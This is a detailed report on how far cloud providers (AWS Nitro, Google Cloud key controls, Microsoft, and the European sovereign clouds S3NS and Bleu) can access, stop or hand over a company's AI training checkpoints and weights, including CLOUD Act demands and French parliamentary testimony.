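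The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues list the verified parts, which include the main calls for managing virtual machines, calls for powering them on and off, and some error handling. They had not yet verified how the engine manages PCI devices, which include GPUs. The proof also holds only if the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly, so a flaw in the processor could still leak data.

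The engine runs on all machines with Graviton5, Amazon's own general-purpose processor. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026) names the first two types, M9g and M9gd, and two more planned for later in the year, C9g and R9g. None of these is a GPU machine. The example company could prepare its training data on an M9g machine with the engine's protection, but its 64 GPUs would depend on the older hypervisor. Even if AWS built a GPU machine around Graviton5, the most relevant part of the engine would still need to be proved.

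GPU machines also have a Nitro Controller, for which AWS has narrower proofs. These show that the code the controller uses to interpret commands from the network is free of memory errors. This makes it harder for an attacker to take over the host with a malformed command, but doesn't show that the hypervisor keeps the company's weights private.

None of these proofs protects a job from being stopped. The engine's verified calls include the one that shuts a machine down.

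### Who checks the updates

AWS writes, signs and installs the software on its hosts. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes the process. At least one colleague and one experienced EC2 engineer review each change, and a separate AWS security team also reviews significant ones. The change must then pass automated tests. Only the automated release system can use the signing key, and it logs each signature. AWS installs the new version in waves across its data centres and automatically rolls it back if something goes wrong.

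These checks would probably stop a dishonest employee from adding a way to read customers' memory. Redford and Kuan concluded that even someone with an operator's or developer's access could not get an unauthorised function into the system. But every check takes place inside AWS. If AWS's management wanted a command that copied a machine's memory, the command would be authorised and could go through the same reviews and get the same signature, which shows that AWS released the software but not what the software does.

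Doing this secretly would still be difficult. The design forbids special versions of the software for a single customer's machine, so AWS would have to install the new command widely or break its own rule. If AWS installed it widely, more engineers would see it, and one might object or talk to a journalist. But a command present on every host could still be used to copy the memory of one chosen machine, just as the stop command can be used to stop only one.

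On Graviton5 hosts, AWS would also have to change the Isolation Engine, because the rest of the hypervisor can't reach customers' memory. Adding a call that revealed private data to an operator would contradict the confidentiality proof, so AWS would have to weaken the specification or leave the call unproved. An outside expert could notice either change if AWS published each version. Saidi wrote in June 2026 that AWS planned to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Those third parties would also need evidence that the hosts were running the version they had inspected.

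The example company would have little chance of noticing such a change. AWS can replace the entire hypervisor under a running machine, and it calls the effect on performance "near-imperceptible". Copying the weights would not alter the training run. AWS's log should record the command, but the Nitro development team manages that log, and AWS describes no way for customers to read it. AWS says that separate teams run its access controls and its monitoring, which would make it harder for one team to hide its actions.

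AWS also offers attestation, which gives cryptographic evidence of the software a machine is running. AWS introduced it for ordinary EC2 machines in 2025 (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). The example company could use attestation to confirm that a machine had started with the right software before giving it the key to the checkpoints. But this evidence covers the software inside the virtual machine, not AWS's hypervisor underneath.

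Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines for especially sensitive data, have the same limitation. Trust in them depends on chips that AWS designed. According to Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), users have to assume that the hypervisor works correctly and is not malicious.

AWS sells some machines that let customers rely less on AWS's assurances and partly on AMD instead. These machines use SEV-SNP, a confidential computing feature of AMD's processors, which AWS says encrypts each machine's memory with a separate key. But SEV-SNP encrypts the processor's memory, not the GPU memory that holds most of the weights during training.

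### What the service terms promise

After the NCC review, AWS added the restriction on its staff to its service terms, according to Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*. In the clause, AWS states that its personnel have no access to customers' content on Nitro machines, and no "technical means or APIs" to read, copy, extract or change it. The clause also covers encrypted network disks attached to those machines, and in it AWS promises to log every use of its administrative commands.

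The clause gives customers more protection than a design paper does, because AWS would breach its contract if it secretly added an access path while the clause was in force. But the clause only describes the current system. It doesn't oblige AWS to keep the design or to warn customers before changing it, and AWS can revise its standard terms by posting a new version. Under the same terms, AWS may install upgrades and promises only "reasonable efforts" to announce scheduled maintenance.

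The clause is also narrower than AWS's technical claim. In its design paper, AWS says that no "system or person" can read a machine's memory, but the contract mentions only personnel. AWS could argue that the contract allows a program to scan customers' memory as long as it shows nothing to staff, although such a program would contradict the design paper.

AWS can investigate a customer without reading its machines, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military unit. Its terms require customers to provide information about their content when AWS reasonably requests it to check compliance. If AWS reasonably believes that content is illegal or seriously breaches the agreement, it can ask the customer to remove it. After two business days, AWS may disable the content itself, or suspend the service if it can't disable the content. It may disable content without notice if it is illegal or threatens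 the service, or if a government orders it. The example company might therefore have to explain what its model was for, even though AWS couldn't look at the weights.

AWS also promises in its contract terms not to use a customer's content, or data about that customer's usage, to compete with the customer's products. A customer would find it hard to check whether AWS keeps this promise.

### GPU machines, SageMaker and Bedrock

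AWS extends its claim about virtual machines to AI hardware. AWSInsider (2024) quoted the company as saying that no employee can access the data customers send to a GPU or other AI chip. AWS named the P4, P5, G5 and G6 series of GPU machines and its own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia. The NCC review did not discuss GPUs separately.

Nitro alone may not keep customers' data from AWS staff in the company's managed AI services. SageMaker trains and runs customers' models, and Bedrock gives customers access to finished models through an API. Both services probably run on Nitro hosts, which would keep the hosts' operators out of the virtual machines. But Nitro does not protect a virtual machine from the software inside it, and in a managed service some of that software belongs to AWS. The data's privacy therefore also depends on whether the staff who run the service can log in to its machines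 or change its software to record the data.

AWS says its operators have no technical means of reaching customer data in some of its services. Its examples are EC2, the key management service, Lambda (which runs short programs on demand), EKS (its Kubernetes service) and Wickr (an encrypted messaging service). It doesn't name SageMaker or Bedrock. AWS makes a weaker claim about all its systems, which is that it designs them to prevent staff from accessing customer data "for any unauthorized purposes". This leaves room for authorised access. AWS also says that its operations never require staff to access, copy or move a customer's data without the customer's knowledge and authorisation, and that it can trace each operator's action to a named person.

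Wilson presents Nitro as protection for the inputs and outputs of AI models, and says operators must not see a model's weights while it runs. He doesn't distinguish in his slides between a model on the customer's own virtual machine and one in a managed service, so the slides don't show what SageMaker or Bedrock staff can do.

AWS restricts how its services use one another's data. If SageMaker needs an encrypted checkpoint from the company's storage, it has to prove to the storage service that the company authorised the request. The company can see the request in its own log, so it would know that SageMaker had opened the checkpoint, but the log wouldn't show what SageMaker did with the decrypted weights.

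Bedrock's software also examines some customers' data for AWS's own purposes. Under the AWS terms, Bedrock's automated abuse detection may apply to AI features in other services, including SageMaker's assistants for working with data and customising models. These features may also process content in a different region to improve performance. These terms cover the AI assistants, not ordinary SageMaker training jobs.

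A company that wants help managing a large training job, and still wants to be covered by AWS's stronger claim, could use EKS with GPU machines from EC2. AWS says its operators have no technical access to customer data in either service. The company would have to set up and maintain more of the training software itself.

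## Google Cloud's access approvals and externally held encryption keys

Google Cloud's customer controls mostly protect stored data. A customer can require Google's staff to ask for consent before they look at its data, and can keep an encryption key outside Google's systems and refuse to let Google use it. These controls could protect the example company's stored checkpoints, but they do little for the weights in GPU memory and cannot keep the job running.

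### How envelope encryption works

Cloud providers usually encrypt stored files with two keys, a method called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the file, and a main key encrypts the data key. Based on the procedure in Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*, saving a checkpoint takes four steps:

1. The software that saves the checkpoint generates a new data key.
2. It encrypts the checkpoint with the data key.
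3. It sends the data key to the key service, which encrypts it with the main key and sends it back.
4. It stores the encrypted checkpoint together with the encrypted data key.

To read the checkpoint, the software sends the encrypted data key to the key service. If the software has permission, the key service decrypts the data key and returns it, and the software uses it to decrypt the checkpoint. The main key never leaves the key service.

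The key service handles only the data key, which is typically 32 bytes long, so one main key can protect terabytes of checkpoints. Whoever controls the main key can make all of them unreadable by refusing requests to decrypt their data keys. But software that already has a decrypted data key can keep using it, so a refusal affects only later requests.

### Who holds the main key

By default, Google owns and manages the main keys, and it typically uses the same ones for many customers. It splits stored data into chunks of up to several gigabytes, each with its own data key. When a Google service needs a chunk, Google's internal key store checks that the service is authorised and returns the data key. The customer plays no part in this and can't refuse the request.

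The customer decides which Google services may use a customer-managed key, and can disable or destroy it. Google still stores the key and runs the software that checks the customer's permissions. Refusing permission stops Google's services and individual engineers from using the key, but Google as a company could change the software that enforces the refusal. Generating the key elsewhere and importing it doesn't prevent this, because Google then holds a copy. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, therefore distinguishes keys that originate outside the cloud from an external key service.

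An external key stays in a key manager that the customer or a specialist company runs outside Google. To encrypt a data key, Google first encrypts it with its own key, then sends the result to the external key manager, which adds a second layer of encryption. Reading the data requires both keys, so the customer can't decrypt it without Google. Google Cloud says it never stores or caches the external key, so it can't remove the outer layer without the key manager.

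The customer can also encrypt data before uploading it and keep the key to itself. Google then stores a file it can't read. This works well for archived checkpoints, but the customer has to decrypt a checkpoint on the rented GPUs to resume training there. A managed AI service also needs a readable copy of the model.

| Arrangement | Who can decrypt stored data? | Who can refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's key | Google | Google |
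| Customer-managed key | Google's services, with the customer's permission | The customer, through Google's software, and Google |
| External key | Google and the key manager, only together | The customer, through the key manager, and Google |
| Encryption before upload | The customer | The customer, though Google can withhold the encrypted file |

Google also lets customers supply their own key for it to use temporarily. Google Cloud's *Deprecation of customer-supplied encryption keys (CSEK) in Compute Engine* explains how customers who use this option for virtual machine disks can move to customer-managed keys.

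### Access Transparency and Access Approval

Google Cloud denies its staff access to customer data by default. It grants access temporarily and only for a current business reason, such as an open support ticket, much as Microsoft does with just-in-time access.

Access Transparency gives customers a log of what Google's staff do with their data. According to a white paper by Google Cloud (2020), the entries appear in near real time and include the reason for the access and the location of the employee's office. The log is more informative than Microsoft's Lockbox log, which records only the customer's decision.

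With Access Approval, the customer also receives a request for consent by email or automated message and can approve or deny it, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*. The customer can revoke an approval at any time, which would help if the example company noticed an engineer opening checkpoints unrelated to its support ticket.

Google makes no Access Transparency entry in five situations, which Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists:

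- The law forbids Google to tell the customer.
- The customer has given the Google employee access through its own permission settings. Its ordinary audit log then records the activity, if that log is on.
- The employee isn't targeting customer data, for example when calculating the average size of records across many customers.
- The employee sees only a name, such as that of a virtual machine or storage area.
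- Google's standard automated systems access the data.

The same exclusions apply to Access Approval. The exclusion for automated systems is the broadest, and it resembles the AWS contract clause that covers only personnel. Google says these systems run only code that has passed a security and privacy review by several people. That makes it hard for one employee to add a program that copies checkpoints, but customers have to rely on Google's review because Access Transparency doesn't show them what the programs read. The exclusion for names is easier to handle because customers can keep confidential information out of machine names.

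Another exception to Access Approval lets Google approve its own access request during an urgent outage. The customer's records then show the request as automatically approved. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* said that self-approval was disabled for certain European and partner-run packages. The later version omits that sentence, and it is unclear whether the practice also changed.

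Customers can close this gap by having Google sign approvals with a key the customer controls. They also need Key Access Justifications, which lets them refuse requests to use that key.

### Key Access Justifications

With Key Access Justifications, Google states a reason each time it asks to use the main key. The customer decides in advance which reasons to accept, and software applies this policy to every request. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, the feature is available only with certain packages of Assured Workloads, a product for customers with regulatory or location requirements.

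If the key is in Google's own service, Google's software enforces the policy. If the key is held externally, the external key manager can enforce the policy instead, and Google can't change it there. Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* lists Fortanix and Thales as companies whose key managers support this.

The table shows the main reasons from Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* and what Google says happens if the customer refuses them.

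| Google's stated reason | Example | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own access | The training job loads a checkpoint | The service becomes unavailable |
| An automated Google operation | Google backs up the data | The service becomes unavailable |
| Support the customer requested | An engineer investigates a ticket | Google can't resolve some tickets |
| Google's own troubleshooting | An engineer repairs corrupted storage | Lower reliability and more difficulty recovering from outages |
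| A security or abuse review | Google checks for a breach of its terms | None stated |
| A legal demand | Google responds to a court order | None stated |

The example company could accept only the first two reasons and still run its job. But if it refused an abuse review, Google might suspend its account instead, as Google's terms allow in some cases.

Google modifies the first two codes to warn that, within the past seven days, a Google administrator has reset the customer's most powerful account or Google has used emergency access in the same project or folder. Without this warning, someone who took over the account could pass for the customer. But a company that refused the modified codes would also block its own training job for up to seven days after a legitimate reset.

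Sometimes Google gives no precise reason for a request. One code covers requests for which no reason is available, perhaps because of a bug, and another covers services that don't fully support the feature. A third is a catch-all for when an internal fault prevents Google from giving a more precise code. Google recommends that customers accept the catch-all code to avoid outages, but it can also cover access that Google's staff initiate to keep systems reliable. A customer who follows this advice might therefore allow access by an engineer whom its policy would normally block.

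The full exemptions Google Cloud listed in September 2025 were local disks, the automatic restart of virtual machines, and operations on machine images, which are saved copies of a machine's configuration and disks.

### Why the reason has to be true

The key manager can verify that a request comes from Google, but not that the reason Google gives for it is true. If Google described an engineer's access as the customer's own, the key manager would approve it. The customer can't prevent this by rejecting all requests that give that reason, because that would also stop its own job.

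In *Key Access Justifications*, Valente (2019) announced the feature for Google and wrote that Google would have no way to decrypt stored data without the customer's approval. He also wrote that the product included Google's commitment to protect the integrity of the reasons it gives for requesting decryption. An external key technically prevents Google from decrypting the data on its own, but the approval is worth much less without that commitment, because customers rely on it to know what they are approving.

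Google's internal code reviews should make it hard for a single employee to send a false reason. They offer less protection if Google's management decides to send one or a government forces Google to. No public evidence suggests that Google has ever sent a false reason.

The company can make some kinds of deception riskier by comparing its key manager's log, which Google doesn't control, with its own activity. If the job saves a checkpoint once an hour, a request at 3:20 to decrypt last week's checkpoint, supposedly for the company itself, should raise suspicion. Google's own log is less useful for this, and Google writes the entry only after using the key, which is too late for the company to refuse.

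Comparing logs can't reveal every copy of the data, because Key Access Justifications covers only the moment when stored data is decrypted for use. When a job legitimately loads a checkpoint, Google's software receives the data key and could copy the contents without a second key request.

### Revoking an external key during a training run

Suppose the example company runs its eight machines on Google Cloud and protects its network disks and stored checkpoints with an encryption key held outside Google. At noon on the eighth day, just after saving a checkpoint, the company decides it no longer trusts Google with the model and revokes the key.

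The company can block use of the key in two places. If it withdraws Google's permission in the external key manager, Google's next request should fail, because Google has no copy of the external key. The company can also disable the key in Google's key service, which keeps a reference to the external key. Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency* says a disabled key usually remains usable for up to a minute, and in exceptional cases for several hours. Removing a user's or service's permission to use the key takes effect within seconds.

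The company and Google can no longer read or copy the stored checkpoints, and the job's next save, at one o'clock, fails. Whether training continues after that depends on the company's code. Anyone with sufficient permission can still list and delete the checkpoints, because Google Cloud doesn't use the customer's key to encrypt most of the information about a file, such as its name.

After a key is revoked, disks already attached to machines probably keep working, as they do on AWS, because the hosts still have the data keys. According to Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys*, Google shuts the machines down within seven hours of the revocation if the customer chose that setting. Otherwise they keep running, but once they stop, they can't start again with those disks.

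Google describes the shutdown setting for keys that customers disable or delete in its own service. It doesn't say whether the setting also works when a customer refuses access only through the external key manager, which Google might mistake for a technical fault. A customer should therefore revoke the key in both places.

It is also unclear who else holds copies of the data keys. According to the technology blog Matrixpost, when customers supply their own keys, the key material is in the memory of the hypervisor and of the software that manages the cluster. If automatic restart is on, Google also stores the disk keys encrypted with its own keys. The exemption for automatic restart suggests that Google might do the same for disks that use external keys, although Google also says that a machine can't start if one of its disks has a revoked key.

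**Local disks** are unaffected because they always use Google's keys. Google Cloud's *Encrypt disks with customer-supplied encryption keys* says Google deletes those keys when the machine is terminated.

Revoking the key doesn't affect the weights in GPU memory, which are already unencrypted, so the GPUs can keep training. If Google took the full seven hours to shut the machines down, the 64 GPUs could do another 448 GPU-hours of work, but the company couldn't save the results to its protected storage.

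| Item | After revocation | How quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored checkpoints | Unreadable, but possible to delete | At the next request, or usually within a minute if disabled in Google's service |
| Attached network disks | Probably still readable | Until the machine stops, within 7 hours if the shutdown setting is on |
| Data keys on the hosts | Probably still in memory | As for attached disks |
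| Local disks | Still readable | Until the machine is terminated |
| Weights in GPU memory | Still unencrypted | Until the machine stops |

Without the shutdown setting, the machines might keep running for the remaining six days, because Google schedules maintenance on its newer GPU machines only about every 90 days. Revoking the key is therefore a poor way to stop them in an emergency. To protect the model, the company should copy its last checkpoint elsewhere, stop the machines and then revoke the key, though it still needs Google's control plane to carry out the stop command.

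Revoking the key works better on a finished model served through Google's managed AI service, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *CMEK* says the service automatically withdraws a deployed model when the customer disables the key, even though the key doesn't encrypt the model in memory.

The company can reverse all this by enabling the key again, but it has to restart the machines itself. Destroying the key is permanent, so Google's key service delays the destruction to guard against mistakes. The delay is 30 days by default and at least 24 hours for most keys, according to Google Cloud's *Key version states*.

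### The cost of an external key

An external key adds another system that can fail. If the key manager is unreachable, Google's services may be unable to read or write data. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* compares the resulting errors to those from a disabled key. After access returns, Google's managed AI service can take up to ten more minutes to recover.

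The amount of computing time lost depends on when the key manager fails. If it failed for four hours during ordinary training, the company could miss four hourly checkpoints. The job might continue, but a crash just before the next successful save would destroy up to five hours of work, or 320 GPU-hours, instead of one hour, or 64 GPU-hours. If the key manager failed just after the machines stopped for maintenance, they couldn't restart, and all 64 GPUs would be idle for four hours, or 256 GPU-hours.

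Google advises customers who can't tolerate the risks of external keys to keep their keys in Google's own service. The external key manager also has to be close enough to respond quickly. The customer needs a support contract with the key manager's supplier, and may have to work with both the supplier and Google to find a fault. If the customer loses the external key, Google can't recover the data.

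Some of Google's AI features don't work with customer-managed keys, and presumably don't work with external keys either. The Agent Platform supports customer-managed keys for custom training jobs, including the code and data on the machines' disks. It doesn't support them for tuning models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, or for some batch predictions on images. The only generative AI tuning pipelines Google lists as supported are those for BERT and T5, two older language models, and for image generation on GPUs.

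The Agent Platform can also store conversations with a model, for up to 24 hours with the Gemini Live API and seven days with the Interactions API. Customers can use their own key for this data only if they choose Google's US or EU multi-region. So even if a company trained its model under an external key, a feature it added later might store users' data under Google's key.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's equivalents

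Amazon and Microsoft also offer customer-managed keys, and both let customers import keys generated elsewhere. AWS has offered external key stores since 2022. As with Google, decryption requires both the provider's key and the external one. AWS tells the key manager which identity and AWS service are making the request, and the customer can refuse on that basis. Unlike Google, it doesn't give a reason for the request. The key manager must respond within a quarter of a second, so a slow connection is almost as disruptive as an outage.

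Microsoft has traditionally kept Azure customers' keys in its own data centres, where customers can pay for a dedicated group of hardware security modules (devices that store keys and use them without releasing them). In June 2025 it announced external key management for Azure, which would let customers keep keys on their own premises or with another company. It already offered encryption with two keys, one of which the customer holds, for especially sensitive Microsoft 365 documents.

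Google's stated reasons give customers more information than the other two providers appear to offer. But AWS customers with GPU machines on Nitro hosts have some protection for data in use, which an external key can't provide at any of the three providers.

### What a key cannot prevent

Google can preempt a Spot machine, suspend a project or delete an encrypted checkpoint without decrypting anything, so the customer's key manager receives no request that it could deny.

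An external key gives Google another way to make a customer's data unreadable, because Google keeps the inner key. If Google suspended the customer's account, the customer couldn't decrypt its checkpoints with the external key alone, even if it had already copied the encrypted files to another provider. If Google destroyed the inner key, the data would be lost permanently, and the external key couldn't recover it.

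Before copying each day's checkpoint to a second provider, the company should therefore encrypt it with a key that doesn't depend on Google's key service. It would have to do this on the rented machines, so the key would pass through their memory. But if Google suspended the account, the company could still decrypt the backup and continue training elsewhere.

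## European sovereign clouds and orders to hand over data

An external key stops a provider from decrypting a customer's files on its own. Without one, a US provider may have to decrypt the files for American investigators, even if it stores them in Europe. European governments also worry that the US could order American companies to stop serving them. AWS, Microsoft and Google together hold about 70% of the European cloud market, and all three now sell or supply "sovereign" clouds, promising more European control.

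Local ownership or encryption can put a customer's data beyond the reach of a US order. But all of these sovereign clouds still use American software and chips, and doing without those is much harder.

### How a CLOUD Act demand works

The US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. An appeals court had ruled that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. Under the act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction has to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. This rule can also apply to European companies that do enough business in the US.

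Suppose the example company stores its checkpoints with a US provider in Frankfurt, and American investigators want them. The demand would go through these steps:

1. The investigators ask a US judge for a warrant and show probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime.
2. They serve the warrant on the provider. A judge can forbid the provider to tell the customer.
3. The provider's lawyers check the warrant and may try to redirect the investigators to the customer.
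4. The provider complies, or asks the court to cancel or narrow the warrant.
5. If the court upholds the warrant, the provider has to hand over the data or risk punishment for contempt of court.

A provider can argue that a warrant is too broad or that obeying it would break another country's law. The CLOUD Act has a procedure for such conflicts, under which the provider has 14 days to object. It applies only if the customer is a foreigner living outside the US and the other country has an agreement with the US under the act. The UK and Australia have agreements. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 but still had none in 2025.

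For a customer in Frankfurt, the provider would instead have to rely on comity, an older principle under which US courts weigh the interests of other countries. The provider could point out that EU data protection law recognises a foreign court's order to transfer personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement, but the US judge could still decide that the investigation matters more.

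At a sworn hearing before the lower house of the French parliament on 13 May 2026, the providers described how they handle these demands (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said that US authorities need a judge's approval and probable cause of a serious crime to obtain the content of customers' data. She was right about the judge and probable cause, but the act doesn't limit US warrants to serious crimes.

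Her description also doesn't fit section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American providers. A special court approves the general procedures but not the individual targets.

European authorities have a power similar to the one in the CLOUD Act. De Bilbao pointed to a 2023 EU regulation that lets a member state's authorities order a provider to produce electronic evidence, wherever it is stored. A sovereign cloud may protect the example company from an American order, but German authorities can still order the provider to hand over the company's data.

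### When the provider cannot decrypt

The CLOUD Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data. A provider without the key can hand over only the encrypted file. Google's representative told the French hearing that the company answers judges' requests even if the material is unusable.

Microsoft said it couldn't produce readable data if customers kept the keys in their own vaults or used confidential computing. AWS made a similar argument about its Nitro hosts, which staff can't log in to.

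A court could make a cloud provider decrypt a customer's checkpoints if the key is stored in the provider's key service, as even customer-managed keys usually are. If the key is stored elsewhere, investigators would have to get it from someone other than the provider.

A court might also order a provider to change its software so that the provider can read a customer's data. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone. AWS could use an ordinary update to add a command that copies the memory a customer is using, but the Apple dispute didn't settle whether a US court could order it to do so.

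### What the providers have disclosed

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. According to PPC Land, the senators asked whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit permission. It-daily's *Legal Director confirmed* quotes his answer: "No, I can't guarantee that." ActuIA quotes another admission from the hearing: "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

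At the 2026 hearing, Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked what the companies would do if they had lost every appeal. Google's representative said the company complies with judges' orders. Microsoft's and AWS's representatives said their companies contest demands or can't access the data, but didn't answer her question directly. Chatelain took this to mean that they would hand over the data. Carniaux's testimony supports her reading, at least for Microsoft.

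The figures they gave suggest that such disclosures are rare for business and government customers:

- **Microsoft** said it had never given a foreign authority data from a French public-sector customer. It counted one case involving a private company in the past three years. It also said it had won a challenge to a FISA order in a US federal court.
- **AWS** said no demand had led it to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the US. When asked, its representative said that this included secret demands.
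- **Google** gave no comparable figure. It receives about 15,000 requests a year in France and answers 80% of them, but these appear to come mostly from French authorities. It publishes only broad ranges for FISA demands, such as 0 to 500.

Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, asked how a company could publish an exact count when US law keeps some demands secret. Outsiders can't check the figures, and AWS's figure doesn't cover individuals. The figures are still useful evidence that US authorities don't routinely take European companies' files under the CLOUD Act. They are much less informative about intelligence collection, or about how a future US government might use its powers.

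### AWS's separate European cloud

Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud on 15 January 2026, with its first site in Germany. It describes the cloud as located entirely within the EU and physically and logically separate from other AWS regions (Amazon, 2026). The cloud has its own control plane, and customers need separate accounts to use it. Amazon also set up a dedicated security centre and a European parent company led by EU citizens for the cloud.

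The people who run the AWS European Sovereign Cloud must live in the EU and can work on it only while physically there, according to Constellation Research's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud available with EU AWS Local Zones on deck*. An engineer in Seattle should therefore be unable to stop the example company's machines. The European staff could still stop them, although Nitro should prevent the staff from reading the machines' memory.

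But Amazon owns the European company. In disputes over evidence, US courts often ask whether a parent company has the legal right or practical ability to obtain its subsidiary's documents. AWS says that nobody outside the EU has operational control, which would help Amazon argue that it doesn't control the data. The US government could reply that an owner can replace managers who refuse its instructions. Managers told to hand over data could therefore have to chobetween obeying their owner and complying with EU law.

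The GPUs may also be a problem for a company that wants to train a large model. In May 2026 AWS added machines with up to eight Nvidia L4 GPUs each, which it recommends for running finished models and for graphics (AWS, 2026). An L4 has 24 GB of memory and about an eighth of the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. If AWS offered nothing larger there, the example company would need about 520 L4s to match 64 H100s, and the slower connections between the L4s would further reduce training efficiency.

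The managed services SageMaker and Bedrock are available. According to AWS's documentation, the choice of Bedrock models depends on the region, so a customer can't assume that a model offered in Virginia is also available in Germany.

### Microsoft's controls on its ordinary cloud

Microsoft has mostly added European controls to Azure instead of building a separate cloud. Its EU Data Boundary, completed in 2025, aims to keep customers' data in the EU and the neighbouring EFTA countries. With Data Guardian, staff who live in Europe supervise remote access by Microsoft's engineers. Microsoft also promises in its contracts to go to court to challenge demands for customers' data.

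These measures limit what individual engineers can do, but Microsoft still controls Azure. It can suspend a customer, and it supplies and installs the updates. A US warrant would apply to Microsoft directly, and the company would still be bound by a court order if a European supervisor blocked one engineer's session.

The advantage for customers is that they keep access to Azure's ordinary services, including a catalogue of more than 11,000 AI models.

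Microsoft also sells Azure Local, which customers can run in their own data centres without a connection to Microsoft. In October 2026, Microsoft announced more AI features for it. Ducellier (2026) writes in *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local* that these features help customers keep operating but don't resolve the exposure to US law. That exposure is probably smaller if the system stays disconnected, since Microsoft then has no data to hand over. Google sells a similar disconnected system, which it says is popular in defence and finance. To use either system, the example company would have to buy GPUs for a two-week job, the expense it wanted to avoid by renting.

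### American software under French ownership

Google and Microsoft also license their software to French companies that run it as their own clouds. Google's representative said that France's certificate for sensitive data, SecNumCloud, excludes providers under American ownership, so Google could serve that market only through a partner.

Google's partner is S3NS, a company majority-owned by the French defence group Thales. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS but no vote or veto. Google Cloud describes the underlying product as a standalone copy of its cloud, isolated from the global one and operated by a local company. Google is also testing a German version.

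Bleu does the same with Microsoft's Azure and office software. Capgemini and Orange each own half of it, according to the European Commission, and it can serve only French organisations that run vital or essential services. The example company would probably not qualify. Microsoft says it has no stake in Bleu and no operational control over it, and that Bleu's cloud is physically disconnected from Microsoft's own.

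In both cases, only the French company should be able to log in or suspend a customer. If a US court ordered Google to produce a checkpoint stored at S3NS, Google could answer that it doesn't have the file and has no way to fetch it. Amazon can't give as strong an answer about a cloud it owns.

The software still comes from the US. According to an unofficial assessment by Abilian, S3NS validates every update, while Google decides the direction of the technology, including when AI products become available. Validation makes it harder for Google to add a hidden function, but an entire cloud's updates are difficult to review, and a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary mistake.

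S3NS is also further along than Bleu. It received a SecNumCloud certificate covering more than twenty services on 17 December 2025, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Cloud Landscape, an independent directory, lists machines with H100 GPUs in *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*, so the example company might be able to run its own training code there. The availability of Google's managed AI service was less certain. Patience (2026) reported in March, in *S3NS & Sovereignty*, that the service's foundations were on S3NS's 18-month plan.

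Bleu had hoped to get its certificate in 2025 (Orange, 2024). In October 2026 it was still waiting, and the certificate was expected at the end of the year (FrenchWeb, *Microsoft 365 dans le cloud Bleu*, 2026). Bleu still opened to all eligible customers that month with several dozen services, and planned to have about a hundred by the end of the year (Clapaud, *Le cloud Bleu est là*, 2026). It isn't clear which GPUs it offers.

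| | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Azure with European controls | S3NS and Bleu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Amazon | Microsoft | French companies hold the majority or all |
| Who can log in? | AWS staff in the EU, but not to Nitro hosts | Microsoft engineers, with European supervision | The French company's staff |
| Who can suspend a customer? | Amazon's European company | Microsoft | The French company |
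| Who writes the updates? | AWS | Microsoft | Google or Microsoft |
| Can it run without the US company? | Yes, according to AWS | Not in its ordinary form | Yes, but without new updates |
| GPUs and AI services | L4 GPUs, SageMaker, Bedrock | Azure's ordinary range | H100s listed at S3NS, unclear at Bleu |

### If the US ordered a shutdown

De Bilbao called the chance of a general shutdown extremely low or even non-existent. She said that cutting off Europe would be "suicidal" because Microsoft operates in 180 countries and plans to expand its European data centres by 40% by 2027. AWS cited a Dutch justice ministry study that judged such events improbable for AWS's European cloud.

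The commercial argument is convincing about what Microsoft wants, but Microsoft might not get to decide. The US could also target a single customer, as it does with sanctions, and losing that customer would cost the provider far less than losing Europe. Google's representative confirmed that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court under US sanctions, couldn't open a Gmail account.

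AWS has made the most specific preparations for a break with the US. It keeps a copy of the source code in Europe and says its European cloud could keep running if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. It also promises customers 12 months' notice before it ends all or part of the service, which would give the example company ample time to finish its two-week training run. But the promise appears to cover the closure of a service, not the suspension of one customer, and a US order might not leave Amazon time to give 12 months' notice.

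An American order wouldn't bind S3NS or Bleu in the same way, but it could stop Google from supplying S3NS or Microsoft from supplying Bleu. Abilian says in its assessment of Bleu that the service relies on Microsoft's core software and updates to keep running. If the supply were cut off, the machines wouldn't stop immediately, and a two-week training run could probably finish. Over the following months, unrepaired security flaws would accumulate, and the operator would have trouble replacing failed Nvidia GPUs if the order covered those too.

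Nobody has tested how long either design would last. SecNumCloud requires operators to plan for losing a technology they depend on, but Google's representative admitted that switching to another would be very complex. Google has also promised that if it has to interrupt its ordinary cloud service, customers will get access to its code. Few customers have the engineers to run that code, and they would still need the hardware.

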